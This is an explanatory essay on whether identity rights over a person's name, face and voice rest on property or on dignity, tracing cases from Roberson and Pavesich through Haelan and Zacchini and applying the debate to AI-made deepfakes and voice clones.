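# Dignity or property: how AI systems should weigh people outside the conversation

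## What are the two conceptions of identity harm?

Identity harm is a wrong done to someone by using their name, face, voice or other marks of who they are without permission. American courts have argued about it since the end of the nineteenth century, when cheap cameras and mass newspapers first let strangers take and circulate a person's picture, but they have never agreed on why it is wrong. Under the property-based conception, identity is an asset that its owner can sell or license, and misuse is wrong mainly because it takes market value from the owner. Under the dignity-based conception, control of one's identity is part of one's standing as a person, so nobody can sell it outright, and misuse is wrong even when the victim loses no money.

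AI systems that generate pictures, speech and video have created a new kind of case for this old disagreement. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a realistic video of her, drunk and ranting at a staff meeting. He wants to humiliate her and isn't selling anything, and she has never earned money from her face. She is an absent third party because she is neither the system's user nor its operator (the business that put it into service) and cannot speak in the conversation. Most people would say that the video wrongs her, but it is hard to explain how on a strict reading of the property-based conception.

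Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* describes a similar real incident. A high school athletic director faked a recording of the school's principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs, and the principal was briefly suspended as a result. Goodyear, a law professor, sorts the damage from such fakes into loss of control over how one appears to others, injury to reputation, and a shame that can drive victims out of social life, and uses "dignity" to name what all three injure. Goodyear cites a count of more than 900 Supreme Court opinions that use the word in many different senses, and the philosopher Ruth Macklin, who dismissed it as "a useless concept". But here it can have a fairly narrow meaning, a person's control over their standing among other people.

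### The early cases

This branch of law descends from *The Right to Privacy*, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published in 1890, two years after the Kodak camera went on sale. Judges had long stopped people from publishing other people's private letters and etchings, and had usually said that they were protecting property. Warren and Brandeis thought this could not be the real reason. Suppose a husband notes in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. The law would stop a stranger from printing the entry, but it would also stop the stranger from reporting the fact in other words, and the fact is no literary work and has no price. A collector who keeps his gems private could also object to a published catalogue of them, even though the catalogue would not deprive him of any gems. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the judges had really been protecting "an inviolate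 personality", and that the same principle ought to cover a person's face.

A victim could therefore recover money for injured feelings without proving a specific financial loss ("special damages"). Truth was no defence, since the complaint concerned the depiction itself, accurate or not. The right did not cover matters of public interest, and it ended once the person published the material or consented to its publication.

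The first state high court to squarely consider a right of privacy rejected it. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), a young woman named Abigail Roberson sued after a flour company put her face on 25,000 advertisements with the words "Flour of the Family" without her consent. She said the humiliation had made her ill enough to need a doctor. New York's Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three. The majority found no precedent for such a right, feared a flood of lawsuits, and left any remedy to the legislature. After an outcry, the legislature passed a statute in 1903 that forbids using a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

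The Supreme Court of Georgia reached the opposite conclusion in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), without waiting for a statute. A newspaper advertisement had shown Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, beside a sickly, ill-dressed man. The caption had Pavesich praising the life insurance he had bought, but he had never bought any. The court held that he could recover "without proof of special damage". It based the right on personal liberty and, forty years after emancipation, likened a man whose face an advertiser uses to a slave "held to service by a merciless master".

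The court in *Pavesich* also allowed people to waive the right, which means giving up a claim against a particular use or person without transferring the right to anyone. It read waivers narrowly, so a person can waive the right for one purpose and still assert it for another. Under this rule, if the colleague let her employer put her photograph on its website, she agreed to that use and little else.

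These cases cannot support the whole dignity-based conception, though. Both concerned advertisements, and the Georgia judges relied on that fact, stressing the advertiser's "mercenary motives" and declining to decide how far the right extended to other publications. The early judges also mixed the language of dignity with the language of property. Judge Gray, whose dissent in *Roberson* the Georgia court adopted as its own reasoning, wrote that an injunction should not depend on damages "in dollars and cents", but also that if Roberson's face had a value, "the value is hers exclusively". Lemley (2019), in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, uses this kind of material to argue that the privacy right had property features from the start, and that it was also broad and bad for free speech.

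### Chewing gum and the right of publicity

Still, something did change in 1953, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* Haelan used baseball players' photographs to sell gum, and its contracts with the players gave it exclusive use of their pictures for a set term. Topps, a rival, signed some of the same players. When Haelan sued, Topps argued that New York's privacy right was personal and protected a man's feelings, so he could not assign it. By that argument, a player could give Haelan only a release, a promise not to sue, and Haelan owned nothing that Topps could have taken.

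The court did not need to answer this where Topps had knowingly persuaded a player to break his exclusive promise, because the ordinary law on inducing breach of contract was enough. But some of the later contracts had come through an independent company, Russell Publishing, and Haelan alleged that Topps had also used some pictures without the player's consent. In those instances Haelan needed a right it could enforce against a stranger to its contracts. The majority held that, besides the right of privacy, a man has a right in "the publicity value of his ..." and can grant it exclusively to someone else, who may then sue. It reasoned that many actors and ballplayers do not suffer when their faces appear in public but "would feel sorely deprived" without the fees, which depend on an advertiser's power to exclude its rivals. The court considered it "immaterial" whether the right was called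 property, since the label only meant that judges would enforce a claim with "pecuniary worth". Chief Judge Swan joined only the part about contracts. The players whose faces were at issue were not parties to the case.

The *Haelan* court suggested the name "right of publicity", now the usual term for the US state-law claim against unauthorised use of a person's name, likeness or voice, mostly for commercial purposes. Lawyers came to treat the right as alienable, meaning that its holder can transfer it permanently, whereas a licence permits only a stated use and leaves the right with the holder. The judges may have decided less than this. Lemley relays the view of Jennifer Rothman, the leading historian of the right and a critic of its free sale, that *Haelan* was a contract case and its famous phrase an aside. The case's influence is harder to doubt. Moldawer's *From Now to Eternity* traces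 to it the often-quoted distinction between a privacy right that protects against hurt feelings and a publicity right that is fully assignable property. In 1977 the Supreme Court, in its only case on the subject, moved further towards the property view by comparing the right's purpose to that of patent and copyright.

### One interest or four

While the right of publicity was gradually becoming a property right, scholars disagreed about the rest of privacy law. William Prosser, the best-known American writer on torts (civil wrongs), surveyed the privacy cases in 1960 and identified four separate wrongs: intrusion on a person's seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, publicity that puts someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, adopted his scheme in 1977.

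Sorting the cases this way gave each wrong its own list of things to prove, which helps judges and anyone who wants to know in advance what the law forbids. It helps the colleague less. Nobody has intruded on her, and the video discloses no private fact, because the scene never happened. False light comes closer, but as Goodyear notes, it requires falsity and malice, and a user who labelled the video as a fake might escape liability for lack of falsity. Appropriation requires that someone take her likeness for "his own use or benefit", and the law has increasingly focused on commercial use. She could lose on every claim for reasons unrelated to how badly the video treats her.

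Edward Bloustein replied to Prosser in 1964 with *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity*, which treated the four wrongs as one. An essay in Walter Jacob's collection *The internet revolution and Jewish law* uses the intrusion cases to explain the difference. Prosser thought the intrusion tort was based on mental distress, so he could not see why courts let people recover damages when they had suffered no serious mental harm. Bloustein thought the law protected dignity, so the intrusion itself was the injury, whatever the victim felt afterward.

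Bloustein's account explains more of the cases, and it gives the colleague a complaint that does not depend on which tort's requirements she can meet, but it is less clear about the limits of the right. Prosser kept appropriation within privacy law, as Moldawer points out, so his disagreement with Bloustein is not exactly one between property and dignity. Two later torts scholars, Benjamin Zipursky and John Goldberg, accept all four of Prosser's torts and read each as protecting dignity.

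### Two tests

The word "property" appears on both sides, so labels are a poor guide to which conception a given rule follows. It is more useful to ask whether the holder can sell the right permanently, and whether misuse wrongs the person even when it costs them no money. Both conceptions allow a person to consent to particular uses through waivers and licences, but they differ on whether the person can give up the right itself.

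Under the property-based conception, a person can sell the right to their identity, and the wrong in violating it lies mainly in the lost value. Under the dignity-based conception, the right can't be sold, and the wrong lies mainly in something other than lost value. Other parts of the law show that whether a right can be sold doesn't settle whether lost value is the main wrong in violating it.

| | Misuse is a wrong without financial loss | Misuse counts only when money is at stake |
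|---|---|---|
| **The holder can sell the right** | Land; an author's right in an unpublished manuscript | Property-based conception: the right of publicity after *Haelan* |
| **The holder cannot sell the right** | Dignity-based conception: the right of privacy in *Pavesich* | Reputation under the ordinary law of slander; roughly, New York's 1903 statute |

People buy and sell land, yet at common law an owner can sue a trespasser who walks across a field and leaves no mark. Warren and Brandeis observed that literary works can also be transferred, and that the common law still protected unpublished writing whatever its "pecuniary value".

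Slander is a clearer example of the opposite combination, a personal right that generally protects against financial harm, than New York's statute. Nobody can sell their good name to another person, and outside a few categories of especially damaging accusation, the victim of slander must prove financial loss. The New York right is also personal, and the Second Circuit quoted a 1915 state ruling that it is "purely personal and not assignable". It covers only advertising and trade, but that limit concerns what the defendant did with the picture, and the victim need not have lost anything. The legislature had Abigail Roberson in mind, and her complaint was humiliation and illness.

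The colleague needs a rule from the left-hand column. Whether she could sell the right makes no difference to her, but it would if her employment contract had assigned her likeness to the company and the company had approved the video.

Lemley points out a difficulty with asking whether the victim lost money. Almost any unauthorised use can be counted as a financial loss, because the victim can claim the fee she would have charged for permission. If that missing fee counts, everybody loses something and the question no longer sorts cases into two groups. This is a good objection to limiting the right by requiring economic injury. It gives less support to the property-based conception as an account of what has happened to the colleague, who would have refused at any price. A lawyer could claim the going rate for the face of an unknown office worker, but that rate is close to nothing and would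 not measure her injury.

### Why the question arises for a model

Courts hear these cases after the harm has happened, and they hear from both sides. Pavesich could tell the judges that he held no policy and that his friends knew it. Goodyear's proposal for deepfakes also depends on the victim coming forward, because platforms would have to take a fake down only once they had notice of it. Goodyear thinks the law should target dissemination, arguing that most of the harm comes from other people seeing the fake, that limits on creation are "legally and technically untenable", and that no filter easily separates harmful fakes from legitimate expression.

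A model asked to make the colleague's video is at the stage of creation, where Goodyear would have the law hold back. It has to make the video, decline or offer something else, usually within seconds. It cannot ask the colleague whether she agreed, or compensate her afterwards. The legal papers address judges and legislators, so applying their arguments to this decision is an inference. Even so, the two conceptions would have a model consider different things. Under the property-based one, the decision would depend on whether the use is commercial, whether the face has a market and who holds the licence, and none of these would count against the colleague's video. Under the dignity-based one, it would depend on what the video does to her standing among the people she works with, and whether she consented to it. The request itself largely shows the effect on her standing, but the model has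 only the word of the user, who wants the video made, and must presume something about her consent.

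## Can a person sell, waive or pass on the right to their own identity?

Unlike the colleague in the humiliating video, many people have signed contracts that let others use their identity. Suppose a singer joins a record label at nineteen and permanently assigns it her name, face and voice. Ten years later, the label wants to use an AI clone of her voice to record songs she has never heard. She objects, and the label points to her signature. Whether her signature is enough depends on how much of the right to her own identity she was able to give up.

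Rothman (2012), in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, disputes the usual view that the right is freely transferable and describes many degrees of alienability between free sale and no transfer. Five of these degrees matter for the singer.

| Arrangement | What the label gets | What the singer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright sale** | The right itself, which it can enforce and resell | Possibly not even the commercial use of her own name |
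| **Exclusive licence** | Stated uses that nobody else may make | The right, but she must turn rivals away until the licence ends |
| **Limited licence** | Stated uses for a stated time | The right, and the power to refuse everything else |
| **Revocable consent** | Permission until she changes her mind | The power to withdraw, perhaps after notice or compensation |
| **No transfer at all** | Nothing it can enforce | A fresh decision each time |

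A waiver for one use is similar to a limited licence, but the wording of a contract can hide how much control a person gives up. A perpetual exclusive licence gives a label almost as much control as a sale, and so would a waiver of every possible complaint. Rothman collected releases from the talent show *America's Got Talent* in which contestants granted exclusive and perpetual rights in their names, likenesses and voices. The 2023 version also covers media not yet invented, according to Mundy-Jackson (2026) in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*.

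### Vetoes, compulsory prices and gifts

The standard vocabulary for such limits comes from a 1972 article by two American lawyers, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. They distinguished three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the holder's agreement, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, an outsider can take it without agreement but must pay a sum a court sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot transfer it, even to a willing buyer.

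The name "property rule" is a little misleading, because the rule is not specific to the property-based conception. It gives the holder a veto, which can protect dignity as well as money. The singer would want a property rule against the label, because a liability rule would let the label make the clone over her objection as long as it paid her. She may also want an inalienability rule, so that she still has the veto at twenty-nine even if she signed it away at nineteen. The dignity-based conception is more or less a property rule combined with an inalienability rule.

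Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for forbidding a transfer. Some people need protection from bad bargains, some want to limit their future choices, some transfers harm third parties, and some things are too hard to price. Rothman thinks identity is too hard to price, since a valuer would have to estimate both the fees a person could earn and how much control that person would be willing to give up. Divorce courts in New York and New Jersey have classed a performer's fame, or "celebrity goodwill", as marital property, but in the cases Rothman surveyed, no court could value it precisely enough to award the other spouse a share.

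The property theorist Margaret Radin argues that some things are "market-inalienable", meaning that people may give them away but not sell them. Babies, blood and organs are the usual candidates. She worries that putting a price on such things teaches us to see people as interchangeable goods. A strict rule against selling would let the singer lend her voice to a charity for free but forbid her to license it to the label for a fee.

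Radin's proposal fits performers badly, and Rothman accepts it only in part, because the people who sue over their publicity rights have mostly sought commercial value. Rothman's own proposal is nearly the opposite. A person could take money for particular uses of their identity but could not transfer the right itself, even as a gift.

### Rothman's case against free sale

Rothman starts by distinguishing the identity-holder, the person whose name, face or voice someone uses, from the publicity-holder, whoever owns the legal right over that use. In her example, if the musician Prince had assigned his right of publicity to Warner Brothers, he would have remained the identity-holder and the company would have become the publicity-holder. The two holders can want different things, as the singer and her label do, although they often want the same things and courts and scholars had tended to assume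 that they do.

With these terms, *Haelan*, the chewing-gum case, looks less like a victory for ballplayers. The judges said that players would earn nothing without a right they could grant exclusively, yet the players in the case were already collecting fees. The new right gave Haelan power over its competitor and, Rothman argues, over the players. Melville Nimmer, whose 1954 article did much to spread the right, was a lawyer for Paramount Pictures at the time. He wanted the right to cover animals too, which could benefit only their owners, such as a studio that owned Lassie's rights. This history weakens the claim that the law adopted free sale for performers' sake, though it doesn't prove that free sale is a bad rule.

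Rothman then rejects the question that begins most of the debate, whether the right is "really" property or privacy. Classifying the right as property doesn't settle whether its holder should be able to sell it, though people who ask the question usually assume that property can be sold and inherited and a personal right cannot. Most American courts call the right of publicity property and still restrict its transfer. Illinois's statute treats it as transferable property but forbids creditors to seize it, and Nebraska forbids any transfer.

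Rothman discusses *Goldman v. Simpson* (2006), in which Ronald Goldman's family asked a California court to transfer O.J. Simpson's right of publicity to them. A civil court had found Simpson, the former football star, liable for the deaths of Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson, and he had vowed never to pay the $33.5 million judgment. The judge refused the request, likening the transfer to "involuntary servitude", although the family did obtain the copyright in Simpson's book, *If I Did It*, after a similar request. With his right of publicity, they could have sold mugs bearing his face and the words "I Did It", commissioned digital performances by him, and stopped him from making commercial appearances.

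The case is a good test of the principle because few readers will feel sorry for Simpson. It is weak authority because a single trial judge decided it, but Rothman found no court that had ever given the right to a creditor.

Rothman proposes three tests for whether a right should be transferable: separability, justifiability and reciprocity.

Separability is the test of whether a thing can be separated from its first owner. A house or a kidney can be, but a face cannot. When scandal overtook the golfer Tiger Woods, his name lost much of its commercial value, and an outside owner of his publicity rights could have done nothing about it. Such an owner could also have damaged Woods by attaching his face to products he disliked. Rothman concludes that a real transfer is impossible, which seems too strong. The buyer acquires a legal claim rather than a face, and courts can enforce that claim for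 a stranger. Rothman's own warnings about what buyers might do assume that courts would enforce it. The test does show that the seller never gets free of the buyer. Unlike someone who sells a field, the singer keeps the voice that the label now has rights to.

Under the justifiability test, Rothman asks whether free sale serves the reasons for having the right. If the reason is a person's control over her own identity, a sale ends that control. If it is to reward the work of becoming famous, licence fees do that. If it is to prevent unjust enrichment, a buyer who signs unknowns cheaply may collect a windfall when one of them succeeds. If it is to inform shoppers honestly about what celebrities endorse, an endorsement the celebrity did not choose is no use to them. This is the best of the three tests, because it should persuade even someone who holds the property-based conception. Rothman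 admits that an outright sale may fetch more than a series of short licences, but would accept that loss.

Reciprocity means that whoever enjoys the benefits of property should bear its burdens. Two bankruptcy scholars, Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman, used this idea to argue that creditors should be able to take a debtor's publicity rights, because a celebrity should not own something that counts as property only when that suits her. Rothman agrees that this is unfair but proposes the opposite remedy. If we are unwilling to let a creditor own someone's identity, we should not let a record label buy it either. Rothman concedes that this test is not decisive. Some states protect a family's home from creditors, and nobody concludes from this that families should be barred from selling their homes.

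Jacoby and Zimmerman had also answered the comparison with servitude, arguing that a creditor who merely uses an existing picture does not make the debtor work. Rothman replied that with computer animation the public might be unable to tell a use of someone's image from a forced performance. That reply was fairly speculative in 2012, but it is much stronger now that the label can get a new recording without the singer performing.

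### When the problem is consent

In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), one of Rothman's examples, the actress Brooke Shields tried to stop a photographer from using nude pictures he had taken of her when she was ten, with her mother's written consent. New York's highest court ruled against her. Rothman notes that during the dispute, Shields had to get permission to print the pictures in her own autobiography. A ban on selling the right to one's identity would not have helped her, because her mother had only consented to a set of photographs, not sold the right. Rothman also proposes letting children reclaim such permissions when they grow up, or requiring an independent review before a parent's consent takes effect, and these measures might have helped.

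The college athletes' cases are about bargaining power. Former players sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the main governing body of American college sport, for licensing their likenesses to a video-game company. They alleged that they had to sign releases in order to play, and the NCAA claimed perpetual rights under those releases. If it had owned the rights outright, it could in theory have kept a player out of the professional football league, which requires its own licence from players. It never tried to, and Rothman observes that the releases look narrower than the NCAA claimed. The requirement they complained of, signing in order to play, was a more ordinary and more serious problem than this hypothetical threat to their careers.

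Contract law has so far done little to deal with the worst of these agreements. In a 1968 case, a baseball player had granted a company exclusive use of his name and image on sporting goods. The court held that the company could authorise a meat packer to use his name and image in its advertising, over his objection.

Rothman would therefore keep licences narrow and short, and suggests terms of one to three years. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would also limit how long such licences can last. An exclusive licence might be acceptable if the licensee could claim only damages for a breach and never stop the person from using her own identity. An actor who agreed to appear in a film could not withdraw from it thirty years later, but the studio would need new permission to reanimate him in a sequel. Creditors could take the income from a debtor's fame but could not control how he used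 that fame.

### Is it paternalistic to forbid the sale?

Kant gives the dignity-based conception its best-known formula. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he wrote that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. On this view, rational beings have dignity, so no cheque from the label, however large, can make up for the singer's lost control.

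Kant's account of dignity does not extend easily to voices and faces, though. He located dignity in the capacity to govern oneself by moral reasons, which is different from having a voice. He also said that skill and diligence in work have a market price, so he did not object to paying people to sing. The singer's contract falls somewhere between selling her moral agency and selling one evening's work, because she sold control over every performance that anyone might ever attribute to her.

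In *Whose Who*, Haemmerli (1999) tries to justify the right of publicity on Kantian grounds. The usual justification comes from John Locke, who thought that people come to own things by working on them. On this view, a celebrity owns her image because she has worked on it. Haemmerli objects that this treats identity as a manufactured object, which lets critics argue that the public helped make it and should be free to use it. Haemmerli instead bases the right on autonomy, which everyone has.

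The example is a truthful car advertisement showing the actor Eddie Murphy in the model he drives. A law professor had said that Murphy's only real interest was in charging for the exposure. Haemmerli answers that Murphy might dislike the advertisement, plan to change cars, or not want to appear, and that he should be able to object on any of these grounds, economic or moral. Haemmerli still calls this a property right, which supports Rothman's point that the word "property" settles very little. But a right based on a person's choices does not obviously prevent them from choosing to sell it.

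Locke also wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". Defenders of self-ownership argue that if the singer owns herself, she may sell what she owns, and that a law that stops her treats her like a child. Georgia's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1982, when it said that the right of publicity "could hardly be called a 'right'" if its holder could not assign it. The hardest case for Rothman is a retiring star with excellent lawyers who wants one large payment now and does not care what the label does afterwards.

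The traditional answer comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that a person who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to abolish it, so respect for freedom is no reason to enforce the sale. Kant had already denied that people own themselves. He thought a man could be his own master but not his own property. Both arguments apply to the singer, though with much less force than to a slave. Rothman says that enslavement is a far greater harm than losing control of one's public persona.

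A French case shows how far an appeal to dignity can go against the person it is supposed to protect. Manuel Wackenheim, a stuntman 1.17 metres tall, began appearing in "dwarf tossing" shows in July 1991, according to his account to the UN Human Rights Committee (2002). That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show at a local discotheque. An administrative court in Versailles annulled the ban, reasoning that even if the show offended human dignity, a mayor could forbid it only in special local circumstances.

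France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, disagreed. Its decision in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) acknowledged that Wackenheim took part freely and for pay, with safety measures in place, but upheld the mayor's power to ban the show. The decision made respect for human dignity part of public order for the first time, according to Morsang-sur-Orge's *Programme des Entretiens de Morsang sur Orge* (2025). Wackenheim complained to the UN committee, which rejected his complaint and found the ban "necessary in order to protect public order", including considerations of human dignity, UN News (2002) reported. IOL's *UN cuts short dwarf's war on tossing law* quotes him as saying that dignity lay in being able to work, and that jobs for people like him were scarce in France.

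*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the Wackenheim case as a conflict between a conception of human rights based on dignity and one based on agency. For identity rights, the conflict is narrower than it appears. Wackenheim could have stopped after any show, so his arrangement was close to the revocable end of the range. A ban on selling an identity protects a person's ability to refuse later, whereas the French ban took away Wackenheim's ability to agree. If dignity means a person's control over their standing among other people, it supports the ban on sale and counts against the ban on Wackenheim's shows.

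A better defence of the French decision is that the spectacle might also lower the standing of other people with dwarfism, who had not agreed to it. But that defence needs some evidence of the effect on them, and it would not justify overruling Wackenheim merely because judges found his job degrading.

The retiring star still has a complaint, because a rule against sale is mildly paternalistic. It overrides what she wants today to protect what she may want in ten years, and it costs her the difference between a lump sum and a series of licence fees. But she can license a clone, even a tasteless one, and renew the licence for as long as she likes.

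### Countries that license but do not sell

Some legal systems already bar people from giving up or passing on the right to their own identity. Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, nobody may renounce, transfer or inherit a personality right, a category that includes rights over one's name and likeness. People may still license their name and likeness. Courts must read an ambiguous likeness licence in favour of the person depicted. Either party may end a licence that has no clear term by giving reasonable notice. The person depicted may also end a fixed-term licence early for good cause, but may have to compensate the licensee. The code extends the likeness rules to voices where they fit.

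China nevertheless has a large celebrity-endorsement industry, which casts doubt on the *Haelan* judges' fear about lost fees. The Chinese rules do shift risk onto licensees, because a person can withdraw permission to use their face after a licensee has planned a campaign around it. Licensees presumably pay somewhat less as a result.

German law is similar for the living, but its courts have had to decide what happens when a famous person dies. After the actress Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, her daughter and sole heir sued the producer of a musical about Dietrich's life, who had licensed the star's name and picture for merchandise and a special-edition car. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that the personality right as such cannot be transferred or inherited, but that the commercial interests it protects pass to the heirs. The heirs can claim damages, but they must act in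 line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. The interests concerned with respect for the person do not pass to the heirs, though relatives can defend them for a time after the death. In a later case, about the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited the commercial protection to ten years after death.

An American student author had proposed a comparable division for the living, in which only one part of the right could be sold. Rothman rejects it because the same use of a person's face can both cost her money and humiliate her, and the two harms can't be cleanly separated. The German court partly avoids this difficulty by requiring heirs to follow the dead person's wishes. That requirement helps less with voice clones, because Dietrich could not have left instructions about a technology that did not exist when she died in 1992. Her presumed wishes are in practice whatever her daughter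 and a judge find plausible.

### The dead

American law has mostly decided whether the right of publicity survives death by classifying it either as property, which passes to the person's estate, or as a privacy right, which ends at death because the dead have no feelings to hurt. Bartholomew (2024) found in *A Right to Be Left Dead* that about half the states recognise some right after death, though the terms differ widely. The right lasts twenty years in Virginia and a hundred in Indiana. In Tennessee, it can last for ever as long as someone keeps using the identity commercially.

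Making publicity rights inheritable can also defeat the wishes of the person who has died. Rothman points out that American tax authorities value an estate's publicity rights at their "highest and best use", so heirs who want to keep a parent's face out of advertisements may have to sell the rights to pay the tax. A performer who avoided endorsements all her life may leave especially valuable rights, and so an especially large tax bill. To try to avoid such problems, the comedian Robin Williams put his publicity rights into a trust that barred commercial use for twenty-five years after his death. Bartholomew reports that experts doubt whether the arrangement will work.

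Bartholomew's "right to be left dead" follows the property model but lasts for a shorter time. Bartholomew argues that other law already deals with attacks on dignity and with deception in most cases. A family can sue someone who torments them with an avatar of a recently dead relative, and trademark law covers false endorsements by dead stars. But existing law leaves a gap for performances, so a studio can build new work out of an actor's old work without paying anyone.

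Bartholomew proposes a term of twenty years for these, roughly one generation. That would give heirs a reason to collect and preserve recordings, and it would let studios finish interrupted films, as the makers of *Furious 7* did after the actor Paul Walker died. Bartholomew fears that a longer term would keep the same dead stars in use and leave fewer opportunities for new ones. People should also be able to renounce the right, so that anyone may use their persona, or to have their online records deleted even if their family would like to keep them.

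The most doubtful part of the proposal is its requirement of prior exploitation, under which only people who had traded on their persona while alive would leave any right behind. The singer's heirs would have twenty years of protection, while the colleague's would have none. Rothman had argued for the opposite rule in 2012, because a requirement like this gives least to those who most wanted to stay out of the market. Georgia's Supreme Court had reasoned the same way in its 1982 judgment on busts of Martin Luther King Jr. Bartholomew accepts that some people would dislike the result but thinks the public gains more from free use.

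In *Postmortem Privacy*, Allen and Rothman (2024) justify protecting the dead by the interests of the living, so their argument does not depend on the dead having interests. "Future-decedents", meaning everyone now alive, care about what others will do with them after they die. The "relational-living", mainly family and close friends, have a stake in how people treat someone they have lost. Society also has an interest in treating its dead with respect. Courts have sometimes recognised the family's stake. For example, a California appeals court let the parents and siblings of a dead teenager sue the highway patrol for invading the family's own privacy after its officers passed around photographs of her body.

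Allen and Rothman argue that, on this account, current law is nearly backwards. It protects commercial value, which benefits companies that own the rights to many dead celebrities' identities, when it ought to help ordinary people and their survivors prevent commercial use of the identities of the dead. They would still limit the right, and *A Proposed Framework for Privacy Rights After Death* (Pareja, 2025) lists duration, scope and transferability among the limits. Allen and Rothman's three groups can also disagree. For example, a daughter may want a chatbot of her mother, though the mother may have hated the idea.

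Neither conception, then, supports a right after death without further argument. Rothman (2024), in *Postmortem Publicity Rights at the Property-Personality Divide*, concludes that such a right makes more sense as a new, independent right than as an asset that outlives its owner. This follows from the earlier argument, since a person who cannot transfer a right while alive cannot leave it in a will. Legislators who want to protect identity after death would have to say whom the protection is for. AI developers have faced the same problem, notably OpenAI, when people used its video app Sora to make clips of dead celebrities.

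### The singer and the label

If the right is freely transferable, the singer loses, because the label owns it and may make the clone, license it to an advertiser or sell the right to another company. She can dispute the wording of the contract or argue that it was grossly unfair, but she can't block the clone just because she dislikes it. In practice, her position would depend on the state. Rothman found in 2012 that the law was unsettled even in California and New York, where people sign most such contracts.

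If the right is inalienable, the assignment fails as a sale, but a court could still treat it as a licence for the uses both sides had in mind when she signed, such as album covers and publicity for records she had actually made. The clone is not one of those uses, so the label needs her permission. Under Rothman's time limits, a licence from ten years ago would have expired anyway. Chinese law would reach much the same result, because it resolves ambiguities in favour of the person depicted.

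Mundy-Jackson reaches a similar result for the United States without a new statute, arguing that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for deepfakes unless a legislature tells them otherwise. This remedy is modest, because it stops the label from enforcing the licence against her in court but does not by itself give her a claim against a clone that already exists.

Applying these arguments to an AI system is again an inference. Suppose an employee of the label asks a model for the clone and uploads the contract. On the property-based conception, a valid assignment gives the label permission. On the dignity-based one, it is evidence that the singer agreed to something very broad when she was nineteen, and the model would still need to establish whether she has agreed to this clone. Checking would be little trouble for the label, which has her telephone number.

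The two conceptions disagree more sharply if the singer makes the request herself. Say she wants a clone of her own voice to try out harmonies for a song she plans to release. Under the dignity-based conception, the model has no reason to refuse, since the voice is hers and she is the one asking. Under a strict property-based conception, the model should refuse until she gets a licence from the label, which owns the right.

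## Is anyone wronged when no money is lost?

The singer's voice earns money that she and her label can divide. The colleague in the humiliating video has never earned anything from her face, and whether a court would help her depends largely on what lawyers mean by "commercial". They use the word for three requirements: that the user had a commercial purpose, that the person's identity had market value before the misuse, and that the person lost money.

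Commercial purpose, market value and financial loss don't always occur together. When a flour company put Abigail Roberson's face on its advertisements, it had a commercial purpose, but nobody had been paying for her face and her complaint was not about lost income. Suppose instead that a rival circulates a fake of an actor to spoil his chances of getting a part. The rival is selling nothing, but the actor's face has a market value and he may lose a good deal of money.

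### The three commercial requirements

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977) did more than any other decision to link the right of publicity with money, but it made none of these requirements a general rule. Hugo Zacchini was a human cannonball who flew from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away in a fifteen-second act. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he asked a freelance television reporter not to film it. The reporter returned the next day on a producer's instructions and filmed the whole act, which the station showed on the eleven o'clock news. Zacchini sued the station for taking his "professional property".

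Under Ohio law, it didn't matter that a news report is not an advertisement. The state's highest court had said that nobody may use another person's name or likeness for their own benefit, whether or not the benefit is commercial. It ruled for the station only because it thought the Constitution protected the broadcast as news. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, reasoning that people who could watch the entire act free on television would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair.

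This loss was predicted but not proven. The fair charged no separate fee for watching Zacchini, and the station had told viewers they needed to see the act in person to appreciate it. Money still mattered to the majority, who said the right had "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". But they were concerned with the value of Zacchini's act, not of his face. They said it would have been "a very different case" if the station had only described the act, with or without his picture.

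Later judges often overlooked that limit. Goodyear searched for decisions that mention the right of publicity near the phrase "intellectual property" and found the word "dignity" in only eleven of 227. That search selects the decisions in which judges were most likely to discuss property, so it probably exaggerates the change, but eleven is still very few.

State laws differ in which of the three requirements they impose.

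| Rule | Must the user have a commercial purpose? | Must the identity have market value? | Must the person have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York's statute** | Yes, advertising or trade | No | No |
| **California's statute** | Yes, goods or advertising | No | No, there is a minimum award of $750 |
| **California's common law** | No, any advantage to the user | No | No, but she must show some injury |
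| **Pennsylvania's statute** | Yes | Yes, built up through time, effort and money | No, if she only wants the use stopped |

Post and Rothman (2020) find in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* that states that require a commercial element in publicity claims rarely make the claimant prove a market loss, and rarely bar her from also claiming injury to her dignity.

An unknown person has more legal protection than many summaries of the law suggest. The short guide *on AI and Personality Rights*, from the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, states that most people's likenesses have no commercial value and that likeness claims "are not designed to protect them". That is true in Pennsylvania but not in California. California's legislature passed its statute in 1971 as a privacy law and included a fixed minimum award for ordinary citizens whose identities had no commercial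 value.

Even an unknown person's face can have a market value among their friends. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), ordinary users sued because Facebook had used their identities to advertise products to their friends. A federal court in California let the claim go ahead, accepting that a friend's endorsement could have a provable value, which the users could measure by how much more Facebook profited from these advertisements than from its regular ones.

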